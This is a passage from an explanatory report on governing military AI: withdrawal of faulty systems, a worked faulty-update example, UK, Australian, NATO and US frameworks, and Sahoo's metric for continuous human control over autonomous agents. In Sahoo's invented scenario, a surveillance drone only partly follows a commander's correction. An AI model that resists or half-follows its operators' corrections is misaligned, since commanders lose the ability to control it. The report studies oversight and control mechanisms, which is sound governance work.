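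Somebody needs the power to stop the system. Under JSP 936, teams must take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. A local commander could withdraw it from one unit, and the central office could withdraw it from the whole force. Stopping a system is much harder once people depend on it. Switching off missile defence during an attack could kill a ship's crew. At XVIII Airborne Corps, 20 people do targeting work that once took 2,000. If those 20 returned to the old methods, they could manage only about 1 percent of that work.

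Forces therefore need to practise without AI. The British directive calls for training in unusual situations that force people back to older ways of working. Such training achieves little if instructors switch the software off only on quiet days, or if everyone knows it will be back in an hour. A more demanding exercise would remove the software for a whole busy day and measure how many targets or deliveries the staff could still check properly. That number would give commanders a good idea of how much capacity the force would lose if they suspended the system.

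### A faulty update, from first report to withdrawal

An invented example shows how much these controls depend on one another. An army has 40 battalions that use the same software to recognise vehicles in drone video. At 6 a.m. on Monday, the central office releases an update that recognises a new kind of camouflage, and 25 battalions install it. The new version also mislabels many tractors as rocket launchers.

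That morning a corporal rejects three such labels within an hour and tells the battalion's AI officer. The officer notes the version, attaches the pictures and reports to brigade, with a copy to the central office. The battalion commander has the authority to restore the old version and does so at once.

On Tuesday two more battalions report the same mistake. The central office runs both versions on 500 pictures of farm vehicles. The old version misclassifies 10 of them (2 percent) as launchers, and the new one misclassifies 70 (14 percent). The system's owner suspends the update across the force, and the register shows which 24 other battalions have it. Twenty of them restore the old version by 6 a.m. on Wednesday. The other four have no connection, and messengers reach them only on Friday morning.

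If each battalion's drones film 30 farm vehicles a day, the update adds 3.6 wrong labels per battalion per day. Twenty battalions used it for two days and four used it for four days, which makes 56 battalion-days and about 200 extra wrong labels. Withdrawing the software does not remove them. Staff have to find and recheck every launcher that the faulty version recorded, which is very laborious unless each entry carries a version number. An uncorrected entry could still be in a database years later, like the one for the school in Minab.

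If nobody had reported the mistake and the office had found it at a weekly review, 25 battalions would have produced at least 630 extra wrong labels. If the office had first sent the update to only three battalions and stopped it after the same two days, they would have produced about 22 extra wrong labels. But the other 22 battalions would have waited two days for software that recognises the new camouflage. Restoring the old version also means missing camouflaged vehicles until developers repair the update. A battalion that faces many camouflaged vehicles and has no farms nearby might reasonably ask to keep the faulty version.

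### What the published frameworks require

JSP 936 is the most detailed of the official frameworks, and there is some evidence of how it has worked. By October 2025, 17 organisations, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office, had appointed senior officers for AI, and more than half of the UK Ministry of Defence's organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The ministry still described the work as at a "formative stage", with local practice varying and a shortage of qualified staff as the biggest problem. This self-assessment is good evidence that the posts are filled, but it gives no figures for incidents, failed tests or suspended systems, so it is weak evidence that the people in those posts catch faults.

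Australia's policy is shorter and leaves more to the officers in charge. The Australian Department of Defence requires controls in proportion to risk, including testing and reviews after incidents, but does not specify what to test after an update. The Accountable Officer also makes sure that the system has suitable human supervision. This flexibility suits a department that uses AI for everything from maintenance to weapons, but two officers could apply quite different controls to similar systems.

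NATO members have committed to principles of responsible use, which include traceability, reliability and governability. Governability means, roughly, that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off, but the principle does not specify who in a battalion should do so. According to JSP 936, a NATO review board was developing a certification standard in 2024, which could make the principles easier to test.

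The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), a Dutch government initiative, addresses both states and companies. Its *Responsible by Design* (2025) contains three guiding principles and five core recommendations. The commission wants developers to build legal and ethical compliance into their systems from the earliest stage, and armed forces to do the same in their institutions. Institutional compliance matters a great deal when AI is spread through a force, since even a well-designed model cannot ensure that anyone acts on a corporal's report.

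Persi Paoli and Afina, who wrote for the same commission, argue that defence ministries already have most of the tools they need, such as contracts, doctrine, operating procedures, rules of engagement and reviews after each mission. Drone crews, for example, follow written procedures for a lost signal, and similar ones could specify who may activate an AI system and how to override it. The two also cover the end of a system's life, because an army that gives an old model to a partner may pass on its errors and security holes. New treaties are hard to negotiate at present, so it makes sense to begin with procedures a ministry can change by itself.

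They are too confident about accountability. They think the chain of delegated authority in principle leaves no gap, because strict procedures determine who may release a weapon. That is convincing for a single strike. But nobody authorised abandoning the eastern road, so it is much less clear who is accountable for that.

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes to measure human control continuously during a mission. The Agentic Military AI Governance Framework is for agents that interpret orders, make plans and use tools over long periods. It divides responsibility among developers, procurement agencies, commanders, national regulators and international bodies. Its central measure is simple:

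Control quality = the lowest of six scores, each between 0 and 1

The six scores measure whether an agent understands orders as the operator meant them, whether corrections change its behaviour, how closely its beliefs match the operator's, how much of its budget for irreversible actions remains, how recently it reported its state, and what share of a swarm still responds properly. The lowest score determines what agents may do, so good results on the other five cannot make up for one serious failure. If the lowest score is below 0.6, agents may take only reversible actions. If it is below 0.2, they stop acting autonomously and follow a preset safe behaviour.

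So far Sahoo has applied this only to an invented mission, in which eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing. After 23 minutes, false sensor data leads three of them to infer that an important target is nearby, and control quality falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells the drones to disregard the target, but one of them moves only 40 percent of its sensor time elsewhere. The score drops to 0.58, and the restrictions begin. The commander then resets some of that drone's beliefs, and by minute 45 the score is back at 0.86.

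The last figure does not fit the formula. By minute 28 the scenario has used 29 percent of the budget for irreversible actions, which limits control quality to 0.71. The budget does not refill, so the score could reach 0.86 only if the commander had enlarged it, and the scenario includes no such increase. The error is easy to correct, but a trial with working software would have exposed it.

A deeper problem is that the framework treats an agent's disagreement with its operator as a loss of control even when the agent is right. The crew of USS Vincennes rejected correct altitude data. In a similar case, a reset could delete evidence that might save an airliner. Agents would at least have to flag the disagreement and show their evidence, giving the operator a chance to reconsider.

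| Framework | Status | A specific requirement or proposal | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's principles | Commitment by member states | People can switch a system off | Certification standard in development in 2024 |
| JSP 936 | Mandatory in the UK ministry | Test old and new behaviour after an update | Officers in 17 organisations, practice still uneven |
| Australian Department of Defence | Official policy since March 2026 | Record every handover of accountability | No results published with the policy |
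| GC REAIM | Recommendations | Build in compliance from the earliest stage | Advisory |
| Persi Paoli and Afina | Recommendations | Keep a logbook of orders about AI | Forces already use such tools for other equipment |
| Sahoo | Research proposal | Restrict agents as control weakens | One invented scenario |

International agreements are much less specific. The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague in 2023, produced a Call to Action, and the second, in Seoul in 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action that 61 states supported. At the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and the United States and China did not. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly passed Resolution 79/239 on military AI, which covers systems from before design to decommissioning. Resolution 79/325, from 2025, set up a scientific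 panel and a global dialogue on AI, but only for non-military uses. None of these documents requires a force to keep a register or withdraw a bad update, but they can influence national rules. Australia, for example, wrote its policy partly to carry out its REAIM commitments.

### Central approval or local discretion

Armed forces have to decide how much a unit may approve by itself. A central team has more test data, receives reports from every unit and can apply one standard everywhere, but it is slow and far from the fighting. The British Army wants the advantages of both central and local approval. It told the ministry that it must plan its use of AI carefully, but that governance "should not be overly bureaucratic".

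Whether updates should be tested centrally or by each battalion depends on how much harm a faulty one could do. Suppose developers issue 100 updates a year and five are faulty. Central testing takes ten days and catches four of the five, while a battalion's own test takes one day and catches two. Central testing therefore keeps two more faulty updates out of use, but delays each of the 95 good ones by nine more days. That delay is probably not justified for a tool that orders spare parts. For software that proposes targets in a town, two faulty updates could lead to dozens of wrong strikes, so waiting may well be worthwhile. But if the enemy changes its camouflage every week, the update will be out of date before the central team approves it.

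Local discretion can also lead neighbouring units to treat the same object differently. Battalions could have different confidence thresholds, as NATO members already do, and a truck could then become a target when it crosses from one battalion's area into another's. Central approval avoids this, but any fault the central team misses will reach every unit.

A reasonable compromise is to let units tighten limits by themselves but not loosen them. A battalion could immediately suspend a tool, shrink its area of use or demand more human review, and explain afterwards. It would need permission from higher command to add a type of target, extend a time limit or install an untested version. The UK Ministry of Defence already goes some way towards this, since it wants people to manage risks at the lowest appropriate level and refer novel or contentious uses upwards. The compromise works less well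 for air defence, where a unit that makes its system more cautious may let a missile through. Commanders would have to agree on air defence settings beforehand.

### American oversight of uncrewed systems

The United States is centralising control over how it buys and fields drones, mainly to do both faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a single office for this on 29 June 2026 through a memo to senior Pentagon leaders, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). The office covers small drones, most uncrewed boats, ground robots, defences against drones, and the AI and swarming software for uncrewed systems. The largest existing programmes stay with the services. In August the Navy set up a matching office to correct years of fragmented practices that had "dispersed accountability", according to the US Navy's *Department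 of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026).

The Pentagon's new office could provide several of the controls needed when AI is spread through a force. It sets technical and safety standards, and it must identify every programme in its area within 90 days of the director's appointment. It can also halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows. However, a list of programmes does not show which version each battalion has, and the Department of War memo does not specify who could order troops to stop using a drone they already have. It is also unclear how the office will share this work with the planned Autonomous Warfare Command.

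The main weakness is that the same office has to deliver drones quickly and decide whether they are ready, so a director who halts a faulty drone also delays the office's own programme. The office decides when a system can enter mass production and oversees operational testing, under a memo that calls speed of execution "paramount".

Independent testers could counter this pressure, but there are now far fewer of them. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent testing office from 126 civilian jobs to 30 in 2025, and that the office now monitors only 15 of about 110 active programmes on one fast-track route (Scanlon, 2026, *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*). The new drone office gives Congress a single place to direct questions about drones, but other parts of the department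 have to coordinate with it before they talk to lawmakers about its programmes. This may make it harder for Congress to hear from people who disagree with the drone office.

### When a supplier controls the model

Most of these controls assume that the force can inspect, freeze and replace its software, but sometimes only the supplier can. If a model runs on a company's servers, the company may change it while the register still shows the same product name. If the company keeps its training data private, a central office that finds the model labelling tractors as launchers may be unable to trace the cause. The company could also end the service or refuse a particular use during an operation.

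JSP 936 advises teams writing a contract to consider long-term access to data and algorithms as well as to the finished model. It requires suppliers to show that they are competent and that any third-party software they build on is reliable. Teams also need to consider foreign export controls, which could prevent Britain from modifying a system it has bought. The law firm Burges Salmon regards newer guidance linked to the directive as an important indication of what the ministry will expect from suppliers. Practice lags behind the policy. In 2025 the ministry's organisations reported a pressing need for more consistent contract terms, and some lacked the expertise to judge what they were buying.

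Suppliers can also make a system safer. A company with twenty military customers may find a fault before any one of them does, and few armed forces could build a leading model themselves. Using models that units control, as Nichols prefers, would reduce dependence on suppliers, though the models would possibly be less capable. A contract can also reduce dependence by fixing the version for an agreed period, requiring notice of any change and letting the force keep a copy of the last version it approved. In the tractor example, the central office could restore the old software in 20 battalions within two days of the faulty release because it had such a copy. If the supplier had held the only copy, those battalions would have had to wait for the company or go back to watching the video themselves.
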